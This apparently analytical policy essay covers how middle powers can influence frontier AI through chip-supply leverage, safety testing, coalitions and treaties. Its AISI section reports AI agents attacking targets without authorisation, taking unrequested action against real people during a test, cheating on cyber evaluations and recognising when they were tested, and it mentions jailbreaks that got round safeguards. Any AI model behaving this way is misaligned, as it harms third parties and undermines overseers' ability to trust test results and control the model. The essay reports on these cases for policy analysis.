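The Netherlands could have a faster effect by ending maintenance of ASML's machines. Without it, yields (the share of usable chips) at Chinese plants would fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Yields at TSMC's plants would presumably fall too if they lost maintenance.

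China's seven years without EUV machines give some idea of what an embargo on machines can achieve. AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) finds that Chinese firms can use several hundred older DUV machines to make near-frontier chips, probably millions of them in 2026. But only about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80, and one analyst believes that Chinese firms cannot shrink their circuits any further with these tools (Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*). China's best models are still only six to nine months behind, but Chinese developers have also used American chips, so that small gap probably understates what a complete embargo would do.

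### What a government gains by hosting data centres

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between where AI chips are, which company runs them and which country's firms designed them. It found AI chips for rent in the public cloud in just over thirty countries. American or Chinese companies run most of this capacity, and the chips are overwhelmingly American designs. A country can therefore host a data centre in which an American company runs American-designed chips.

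The host government has authority over the building, its staff and its electricity supply. It can tax the operator, inspect the site, make it use less power in a shortage, or close it. It can also check the electricity meter for signs of a large training run, which draws a great deal of power for weeks. Such monitoring is a modest version of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect.

Hosting a data centre does not give a government control of the models run there. The operator can encrypt a model's weights or delete them remotely, so a government that seized the building might be left with chips on which it could run only openly published models. A developer can also copy a half-finished model and continue training it in another country. When spare computing capacity is scarce, that move could take months, and the host government would have real bargaining power in the meantime.

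Hosting an AI company's servers does not guarantee access to its models. A country that hosted Anthropic's servers would still have lost access to Fable 5 during the US export controls of June 2026. Japan's Noetra project, which is developing models for robots, will remain exposed to US jurisdiction because it plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

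The United Arab Emirates has probably gained the most from hosting data centres. It became the first foreign partner in Stargate, the American data-centre programme, by offering energy, capital and land. Chatham House reports that it got access to advanced models in return. It still depends on the United States for the technology.

### The costs of withholding supplies

An embargo would hurt the country that imposed it. ASML is Europe's most valuable company, and IO+ reports its finance chief's estimate that a full ban on servicing its machines in China alone could cut its revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. European customers could not make up for lost sales abroad, since by September 2026 ASML had sold "absolutely nothing" in Europe that year (DCD's *ASML’s revenue share drops to zero percent in Europe*).

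A Dutch embargo aimed at the United States would harm Taiwan and South Korea first. *ASML CEO Warns Europe is 'Quite Behind' in AI Race* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the United States buys 80 per cent of advanced chips. But the United States provided only about 16 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, because most of those chips are made in Asia. To deprive American developers of chips, the Dutch would have to stop supplying TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, which would harm the partners the Netherlands would most need.

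China and the United States could both retaliate against Europe. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China retaliated, and the disruption shut Honda factories in Mexico. Brookings warns that the United States could put conditions on exports of AI chips, tighten cloud contracts or impose tariffs on semiconductors. Europe would then lose access to the technology it was trying to influence.

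Taiwan could slow American developers sooner than the Netherlands could, but it would find that power even harder to use because it relies on American arms to deter a Chinese invasion. Japan and South Korea host American troops, and the Dutch depend on the United States through NATO. These governments would probably risk American protection only if they thought the AI project itself threatened their survival.

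Withholding a product also encourages others to replace it. In 2019 Japan tightened its controls on sales of photoresist and two other chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean factories kept running, and the Korean government began funding domestic substitutes. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from less than 10 per cent in 2021 to more than 25 per cent in 2026. But CSIS says Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1 per cent of the country's needs. Lithography can therefore remain a chokepoint for years after China has replaced simpler tools, though threatening to withhold it still gives China a reason to spend more on an alternative.

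Brookings concludes that these countries should not use their supply positions to apply pressure, and should treat mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on both sides. This is sensible for ordinary disputes, but it would leave them with little to bargain with if Washington restricted access to AI anyway.

### Trading cooperation for access

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, expects American companies to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and other democracies to fall behind. But the United States needs those democracies' chips and chip-making machines to stay ahead of China. Forethought proposes that the democracies keep supplying them if their companies can buy frontier AI on the same terms as American companies and their armed forces get comparable access.

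Forethought suggests several ways to secure this. Governments could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in AI companies once these go public. They could encourage wide use of American AI, so that cutting it off would be expensive for the companies. If the United States still refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead. Forethought admits that this threat is far outside current politics. Much later, they might demand the means to disable American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

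While the bargain works, trade continues, so it avoids most of the harm an embargo would do. Its weakest part is the threat to turn to China. The Dutch could not keep the right to sell China even older machines without a fight in Congress, so American officials have little reason to believe that the Dutch could sell China EUV machines. China would also need years to build factories around those machines.

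The United States already gets much of the cooperation that Forethought wants other governments to trade for access to frontier models. Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and Brookings does not mention any guarantee of access in return. Governments could still ask for one the next time the United States wants something, such as their agreement to new controls on China, and they would have more to offer if they acted together.

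Data-centre deals look more practical, because developers need power and sites soon. But a company can promise only what its government allows, so any guarantee would have to come from the US government, perhaps as a standing exemption from export controls, which a later president could still withdraw.

Winning access to frontier models would help a country prepare for AGI, since its hospitals and cyber-defenders could use the best systems, but it would not change how developers build those models. To shape development, a government would have to ask for other commitments, such as a limit on training or better containment of models during tests, and it might have to accept weaker terms on access in exchange.

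Forethought wants governments to ask for one change to the AI itself, which is that superintelligence refuse to help the United States attack or dominate them. It acknowledges that this commitment would bind Washington only if no future government could retrain the AI, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently giving a machine a great deal of power. Other countries would also struggle to verify this. A narrower demand, that military AI obey international law and that the US government publish the rules its models follow, seems much more achievable.

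Forethought advises governments to press these demands early, because their bargaining power will fall as the United States pulls ahead. The Netherlands should keep its bargaining power for some years, since Samsung and SK Hynix plan to use ASML's next generation of machines from 2028 and TSMC from 2030. But a guarantee won in 2027 would have to hold into the 2030s, when advanced AI might help American firms build the machines themselves.

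## Influence through testing models

A country without a large market or a chip factory can still try to influence developers by testing their models. Its government hires people skilled at finding faults, and a developer gives them access to an unreleased model. If they find something dangerous, the developer can fix it, postpone the release, or release the model anyway and risk the government publishing the result. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides whether to release a model.

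The government gives no orders, so testing changes the model only if the developer chooses to fix the faults the tests find.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as a research organisation inside the government. By mid-2026 it had £66m a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5bn. Its annual budget is roughly a tenth of the $0.9bn estimated earlier for training one leading model, so a medium-sized country could afford something similar. Staff may be harder to find than money. AISI pays less than the AI companies, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

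AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on voluntary agreements. It also cannot approve or ban models. In July 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether ministers planned to give it statutory powers. A minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)).

Before a model is released, AISI tests whether it can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. AISI also studies whether the model does what its operators intend and whether it could copy itself or evade control. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI was one of a handful of organisations with early access to Mythos and Fable (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). AISI can test models with published weights, such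 as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, without anyone's permission.

### What developers changed

The best-documented case is from 2025, when AISI worked with OpenAI from May to August on safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. According to the news site CyberScoop, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models without guardrails, and access to its internal monitoring models. Researchers also found an attack that took over another user's agent half the time. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says that evaluations CAISI carried out with AISI led OpenAI and Anthropic to make "concrete security improvements".

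Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave both institutes access at several stages of model development. A foreign government can therefore have some influence before a model is finished. But the documented changes are to safeguards, and there seems to be no public case of a developer retraining a model or postponing a release because of AISI's findings. The accounts also come from the companies and the agencies that tested their models, all of which benefit from describing the work as a success.

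The time AISI's researchers needed to find a general-purpose, or "universal", jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI probably deserves some of the credit, but developers also attack their own safeguards, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed. AISI could still get round the safeguards of every system it tested.

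### AISI's findings in 2026

In spring 2026 AISI estimated that frontier models' cyber capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before (the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*). At the new rate, they would grow eightfold in a year instead of almost threefold. AISI measures this by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. AISI also found that recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

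Other tests checked whether agents stay within their instructions. The AI Security Institute reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

During a routine AISI cyber test in the summer, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took sustained, unrequested action against real people and organisations. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. AISI published a report on the incident and has since tightened the security of its test environment, though it says there is more to do. A government that tests dangerous models can evidently cause the kind of harm it is testing for, and a newer institute with less experience of containing agents would run a greater risk.

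Such test results are also less certain than they may look. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In another experiment, an agent confined to a test environment worked out which organisation was running it. A model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside one. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such tests.

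### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada all created theirs in 2024, and none of the four can compel a developer to hand over a model. Schwab and colleagues found that most such bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied also lack powers. Even CAISI depends on developers' consent. Five leading American companies give it early access, but it has no statutory authority and fewer than 200 staff, The Next Web reported in May 2026.

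The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can demand access to models but is still building up its testing. AISI has years of testing experience but no right to demand access. It would make sense for the AI Office to require access and AISI to help design the tests, though developers might then become more cautious about what they show AISI voluntarily.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. AISI has coordinated it since December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Members have tested AI agents together and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common methods. Several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations.

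The network saves a small institute from inventing its own tests, but it doesn't pay for computing or supply the models, because each developer decides who gets early access. AISI found in July that cheap tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). An institute with little money might therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is.

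### How Britain lost access

In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to organisations in the United States, so AISI could not test it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

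AISI regained access after 17 days. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, though the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said that a country that relies on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

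The pressure to cut off AISI's access came from the company's home government, not the company itself. AISI published its unflattering results on Astra on 28 September, while the White House request still stood, and regained access two weeks later. So an institute does not automatically lose access when it publishes a critical finding. But an institute that depends on goodwill has a reason to soften its conclusions or publish them late, and outsiders would rarely notice if it did.

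Delay could be a more lasting problem than exclusion. If American agencies used the full 30 days of early access that Trump's June order envisages, and a company released its model soon afterwards, British testers would have little time to find faults and the company would have little time to fix them.

Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. That would preserve AISI's access if a company lost interest in testing, but not if the US ordered the company not to share the model. The company would very probably obey the order and sell late in Britain or not at all. A law might also get AISI less than it has now, since the prototypes and staff time that OpenAI volunteered in 2025 are hard to specify in a statute.

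Developers have good reasons to keep cooperating. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate, which few private testers can match. A company also gets expert testing largely at public expense, and can tell customers and legislators that outsiders have examined its model. The escapes of summer 2026 made that reassurance more valuable. But AISI's testing would be worth less to a company that could get the same reassurance from a friendlier evaluator, and AISI now has more competition from American nonprofits.

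### Have companies let evaluators inside?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports and can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts were justified.

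Anthropic's choice of Accenture, the first embedded evaluator it named, is harder to defend. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

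OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The four organisations can see material including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, but only as each evaluation requires. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

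thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because an employee's access does not depend on the needs of one study. Access also helps less if staff are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes (CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026)).

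Embedded evaluators can examine training and internal use, which a government testing a nearly finished model mostly cannot. But they have no duty to report to other governments, such as Britain's or Japan's, which will learn mainly what the evaluators publish. Britain has helped these evaluators indirectly, since Apollo and Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work at Anthropic, belong to an evaluation industry that grew up around AISI.

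### What a finding is worth without the power to act

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, but the public learned of the unauthorised attacks in its simulations only on 28 September. OpenAI may have privately strengthened its safeguards in response to the testing. AISI could not have stopped the release even if OpenAI had done nothing.

Others may be able to act on what AISI publishes. The European Commission could cite a finding when it demands changes from a developer, and a bank could choose a different model. Findings can also change what a government asks of other countries. On 29 November, AISI told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).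 Burnham cited the letter the next day when he called for an international agreement and offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

The benefits at home are more certain, because they do not require a developer to change anything. The government used AISI's results on Mythos to warn British businesses within about a week of Anthropic announcing the model. AISI has also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how defenders can use frontier AI. The autumn Budget provided £500m for testing frontier models, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

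Early access matters for this purpose too, because a warning helps a hospital most before attackers get the model. Parliament has had more trouble than ministers in getting AISI's help. In September the chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

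## Joint demands, treaties and a shared frontier developer

Britain could only wait when the White House interrupted AISI's access to new models in September 2026. A group of countries might have had more to bargain with. Countries that host no frontier developer can jointly make demands of existing developers or fund one of their own.

### Why countries pool their leverage

Suppose ten countries each supply 3 per cent of a developer's revenue. A safety rule requires a change to the model itself, which would cost the developer 10 per cent of its revenue however many countries adopt the rule. If only one country adopts it, the developer will leave that country, because leaving costs 3 per cent of its revenue and complying costs 10. If three adopt it, leaving would cost 9 per cent, so the developer will still leave. If four adopt it, leaving would cost 12 per cent, so the developer will comply.

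| Countries with the rule | Revenue at stake | Developer's cheaper choice | Departures that would break the coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Leave | – |
| 3 | 9% | Leave | – |
| 4 | 12% | Obey | 1 |
| 5 | 15% | Obey | 2 |
| 10 | 30% | Obey | 7 |

A coalition of four collapses if one member leaves, because the other three provide only 9 per cent of the developer's revenue. The developer will therefore concentrate on the most hesitant member. If the remaining three then drop the rule, the developer saves 10 per cent of its revenue, more than three times what it earns in the country that left. It can therefore afford to offer that country something very generous, such as a new data centre. Against a coalition of ten, it would have to win over seven countries and could spend at most about 1.4 per cent of its revenue on each (10 ÷ 7).

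A coalition with more members than it needs has a different problem, because each government may leave the others to act. If five governments are members and four are enough, any one of them could stay out and avoid a quarrel with Washington. Its people would still get the changed model if the developer sells one version everywhere. But if two governments reason this way, the rule fails. One remedy is to have the rule take effect only once countries with, say, 15 per cent of the developer's revenue have adopted it. Then no government has to go first, though a member can still leave later.

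The EU could probably pass the 10 per cent mark alone, since Siegmann and Anderljung estimate its share of the world AI market at 15 to 22 per cent. But the example leaves out the developer's home government, which can threaten tariffs or withdraw military help. Partners would help the EU mainly because Washington would find it harder to punish many countries at once.

### The Call for Control

The widest joint demand so far came from Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, on 21 September 2026. The official text, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three parts:

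1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

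InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), citing Politico, reports that the organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. Leaving this out probably made it easier for governments to sign. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, presented signing as a way to keep enjoying AI's benefits while guarding against cross-border risks (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

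On launch day, the official page listed 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other European countries were Norway, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The remaining countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China and Britain did not sign.

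France is not on the official list either, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that it had not signed. Press reports disagree only about the total. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day after the launch, InfoCom counted 22, and by late October one account counted more than 30 leaders. Some of the difference may come from counting leaders instead of countries, and some from late signatures, since the statement stayed open for signing.

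The Call is not binding. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that it creates no agency or global testing regime and leaves the capability thresholds undefined. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing, but did not promise to pass laws requiring it or say what they would do if a company refused.

Several signatories have something they could withhold. The European Commission regulates a large market, the Netherlands and Germany supply chip-making machines, and the United Arab Emirates hosts American data centres. If these signatories set a consequence for ignoring the first demand, the Call would become a real attempt at leverage. Without one, a developer that ignores the demand risks only some bad publicity.

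### From Paris to Manchester

France held its own meeting on 9 November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) cites the Call for Control among the efforts it builds on, and commits signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

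Only six countries signed in Paris. Five of them (Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) had also signed the Call for Control, so three-quarters of the countries behind the Call did not sign a text with fairly similar aims. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement, and the companies agreed on no shared limit to the risks they may take.

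The most important date may be November 2027, when Britain hosts the G20 leaders' summit in Manchester. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders there to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. People would stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts would assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public would share in the benefits. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in Miami this month.

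The G20 includes both developer states, so an agreement there would reach the governments that can give orders to frontier companies, but either could block it. The Trump administration resists international regulation, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which summarises a Politico report. In the same article, a senior figure familiar with the British discussions describes something close to a "coalition of the willing". Britain may therefore have to choose between weak terms that Washington and Beijing accept and stronger terms that they ignore. It will probably start with private talks and avoid a major move in Miami.

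Burnham also wants international agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). This could spare British firms from changing their practices twice. But Britain would arrive in Manchester with no working rule for others to copy and no conditions on its own market to combine with those of other countries. A year is also a long wait given how fast AISI has found cyber capabilities to be improving.

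An earlier chance comes in June 2027, when governments meet in Geneva for the next AI summit after India's in February 2026.

### Joint conditions for access to markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want middle powers to have a common safety agenda ready for Geneva. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal, which they published in October. Under their plan, countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members would let a company sell in their combined markets only if its models had passed pre-deployment safety tests and an independent audit. They would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system.

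The plan puts the coalition example into practice, with the advantage that no developer state has to agree. American companies would comply if losing those markets cost them more than the tests. The US government would then only have to let them, which it would be more likely to do if the companies asked and if the conditions resembled promises they had already made at home, such as the outside auditors in the White House accord.

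If a condition required testing by foreign evaluators, Washington could still make compliance impossible by telling the company not to share its model with them, as it did with AISI in September. The coalition could reduce this risk by accepting tests from any evaluator that met a common standard, including American ones such as METR. It would give up some independence, but the White House would have less reason to object on security grounds.

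Chinese developers would feel much less pressure because they sell less abroad and often publish their model weights. Joint market conditions would therefore do little to make Beijing comply, except where a Chinese company badly wanted to sell a paid service in India or Brazil.

To shape development, the coalition would also have to state which test results bar a model from sale. If its conditions required only test results, a company could test a model, file the report and sell the model unchanged. The coalition's members have not begun to negotiate those criteria in public.

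### Red lines and an international institution

A treaty would bind governments instead of companies. The usual proposal is a set of red lines, meaning capabilities or uses of AI that no country may allow. One red line might ban systems that can copy themselves to other computers without permission. LaForge and Orr want red lines as well as market conditions. Campaigners who brought the idea to the UN in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

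A red line works only if governments can say what counts as crossing it, detect a crossing, and respond. Crossings are especially hard to detect in AI because a capability may become apparent only after a company has trained the model, and AISI has found that tests run on a small budget can miss what a model can do. A limit on training compute would be easier to check, since inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters. But better software lets developers do more with the same compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

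Støre compares the institution he wants to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and Stubb has said he personally prefers a similar body. The IAEA is a useful technical model because it has decades of experience inspecting sensitive sites without publishing their secrets, but it is an awkward political one. Its inspectors mainly check that countries without nuclear weapons are not building them. The five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and choose which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit. The same arrangement for AI would restrain France or Canada more than the United States or China.

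In October, researchers from 34 countries, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also asked for an oversight body (TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*). It would set safeguards for the whole industry and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, refused to sign because he blames the recent escapes mostly on engineering mistakes. Even if he is right, a register would be useful, as accident reports are in aviation, and governments could start one without settling the argument about existential risk.

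The United States and China would join a treaty with real limits only if each feared an uncontrolled AI more than losing its lead, and could check that the other was complying. Other countries cannot create that fear, but if both governments came to feel it, they could make an agreement easier by drafting the text, developing inspection methods and providing inspectors whom both sides trusted more than each other's. So far the two governments have agreed to a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

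Countries can also adopt a treaty without the great powers. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which the United States, China and Russia never joined. More than 150 countries joined, and many destroyed their stockpiles. A red-lines treaty among countries without frontier developers would have much less direct effect, because its members would have no frontier models to give up.

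### A coalition to stop superintelligence

The AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI have published a more forceful plan. They assume that superintelligence would threaten every country, whoever built it, because its makers might lose control of it or use it to dominate everyone else. They propose that middle powers form a coalition whose members ban work towards superintelligence at home and check one another's compliance. Members would restrict trade with countries that stayed outside and promise to help one another if those countries retaliated. As the coalition grew, staying outside would become more expensive, until the United States and China preferred to join.

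The developer states would comply because of economic pressure and, ultimately, fear of what an alarmed group of countries might do to stop them. The plan therefore includes a means of enforcement, which the Call for Control leaves open. Its first members could also be countries that have little to lose by renouncing superintelligence, since none of them is close to building it.

The coalition would be weakest at the start, when it most needed strength, because its few members could put little pressure on the United States but would already be exposed to its retaliation. Trade restrictions, even on chips, also work slowly, so a coalition that formed a year before superintelligence might well be too late. If governments threatened force, each side could misjudge how far the other would go.

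Whether such risks are worth taking depends almost entirely on how dangerous you think superintelligence is. A government that sees a substantial chance of extinction might accept a trade war to prevent it, but starting one would be foolish for a government that mainly fears falling behind economically. Most governments still seem closer to the second view. Even the signatories of the Call for Control did not ask for a slowdown.

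### Paying for a frontier developer

If countries cannot persuade the developer states, they could try to develop frontier AI together. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht estimates that a competitive project would cost about $500bn over four years, and expects the cost to rise by about $100bn for every six months of delay. He calls his figures educated guesses.

The EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea could in theory afford the sum, which comes to $125bn a year, or roughly 0.4 per cent of their combined output. But the total is more than 500 times the roughly $0.9bn estimated earlier for training one leading model, because the project would have to build its own data centres, run many experiments, and train successive models as the frontier advanced.

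Leicht thinks no finance ministry would pay its share today. The project has no obvious customers, and American pressure could stop it halfway, wasting the money. Private companies have struggled too. Leicht notes that xAI now rents computing power to Anthropic, which suggests that even a well-funded firm may see little profit in coming second. A government might still pay for strategic reasons, as it does for submarines.

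**Compute.** Leicht guesses that the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips. At an assumed $35,000 each, those would cost $105bn, excluding buildings and electricity. The EU plans to spend €20bn on "gigafactories" that hold up to 100,000 advanced chips each, according to *Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations. Five facilities of that size would hold a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary.

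*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, which Yoshua Bengio wrote with researchers in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, is more optimistic. It finds that existing, planned and readily achievable capacity in Europe and partner countries would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. But the *Blueprint* also predicts that staying at the frontier would take significantly more investment, so a coalition might build one impressive model and then fall behind. The two estimates therefore conflict less than they seem to.

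The *Blueprint* reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or now work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is encouraging but proves little about who would move to a shared developer. Many of them have settled in California, and citation counts partly reflect older academic papers, which are a poor guide to who can train a frontier model in 2027.

The project would also need coding agents as well as skilled people. Leicht thinks these agents already do much of a laboratory's work, and the best ones are American. If Washington or the companies withheld them, even star recruits would work more slowly than their former colleagues. He suggests that the project negotiate temporary access and build its own agents first. It could also start with openly published models, although the strongest are often Chinese and governments might not trust them with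 sensitive code.

### How Washington might respond

The project would depend on American chips, and Leicht doubts that the US government would let Nvidia sell enough of them. US officials had just taken Fable 5 off the market because they feared its cyber abilities, so they would be unlikely to help a group of foreign governments build an equivalent that Washington could not switch off. The United States could also retaliate outside AI, for instance by imposing tariffs or withholding intelligence from Ukraine and its European supporters.

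Washington could also buy members off. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, imagines it offering a close ally such as Britain large data-centre investments and an exemption from export controls. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and sees the EU, Canada and Australia as the likely core. To hold even these together, he proposes that they commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that a government that left would lose what it had contributed. This would discourage members from leaving, but it would also make finance ministers more reluctant to sign.

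The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replies that the same countries should first pool the supplies they control and use them to bargain for access to American models. Bargaining costs far less to try, and both plans fail if the United States breaks up the coalition one ally at a time. If the coalition holds, it can later pay for a developer. The argument is sound, except that bargaining first isn't free. By Leicht's estimate, a year spent on it would raise the price of the later project from $500bn to about $700bn. It might also provoke American retaliation before the project had bought any chips.

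### Cheaper ways to become a developer

ECFR's "capability club" would bring together the EU and countries such as Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Its members would fund joint research into approaches to AI that differ from those of the American companies, for example in robotics, instead of racing them to build the same kind of systems. They would share their supercomputers and offer the results of the research to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

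Governments could afford this, and it may produce useful technology. It would give them a frontier model only if one of the alternative approaches worked and American laboratories, which have far more computing power, did not copy it first. Leicht is scathing about European research subsidies of this kind, which he expects to produce results only after the Americans have deployed superintelligence. Still, even a modest programme would train people who understand advanced AI, whom governments need for testing and regulation whether or not the research succeeds.

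A country could instead try to attract an existing laboratory with cheap power, capital and a welcoming government. If the laboratory really moved its headquarters, the new host would become a developer state and could regulate it directly. But an American order like the one on Fable 5 could stop the laboratory from taking its best model with it, and it would still need American chips.

A country that attracts a laboratory by promising light regulation has also given up some of its influence. The company could threaten to move again, and ministers who had made concessions to attract it would be reluctant to risk losing it. Recruiting a team of researchers seems easier than moving a company, but it gives the host country only part of what it needs.

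### Would another developer make the race worse?

A new developer near the frontier would give the others one more reason to hurry and would complicate any later agreement to slow down. Going from two developer states to three would raise the number of pairs that have to trust each other from one to three, and any of the three states could refuse to stop.

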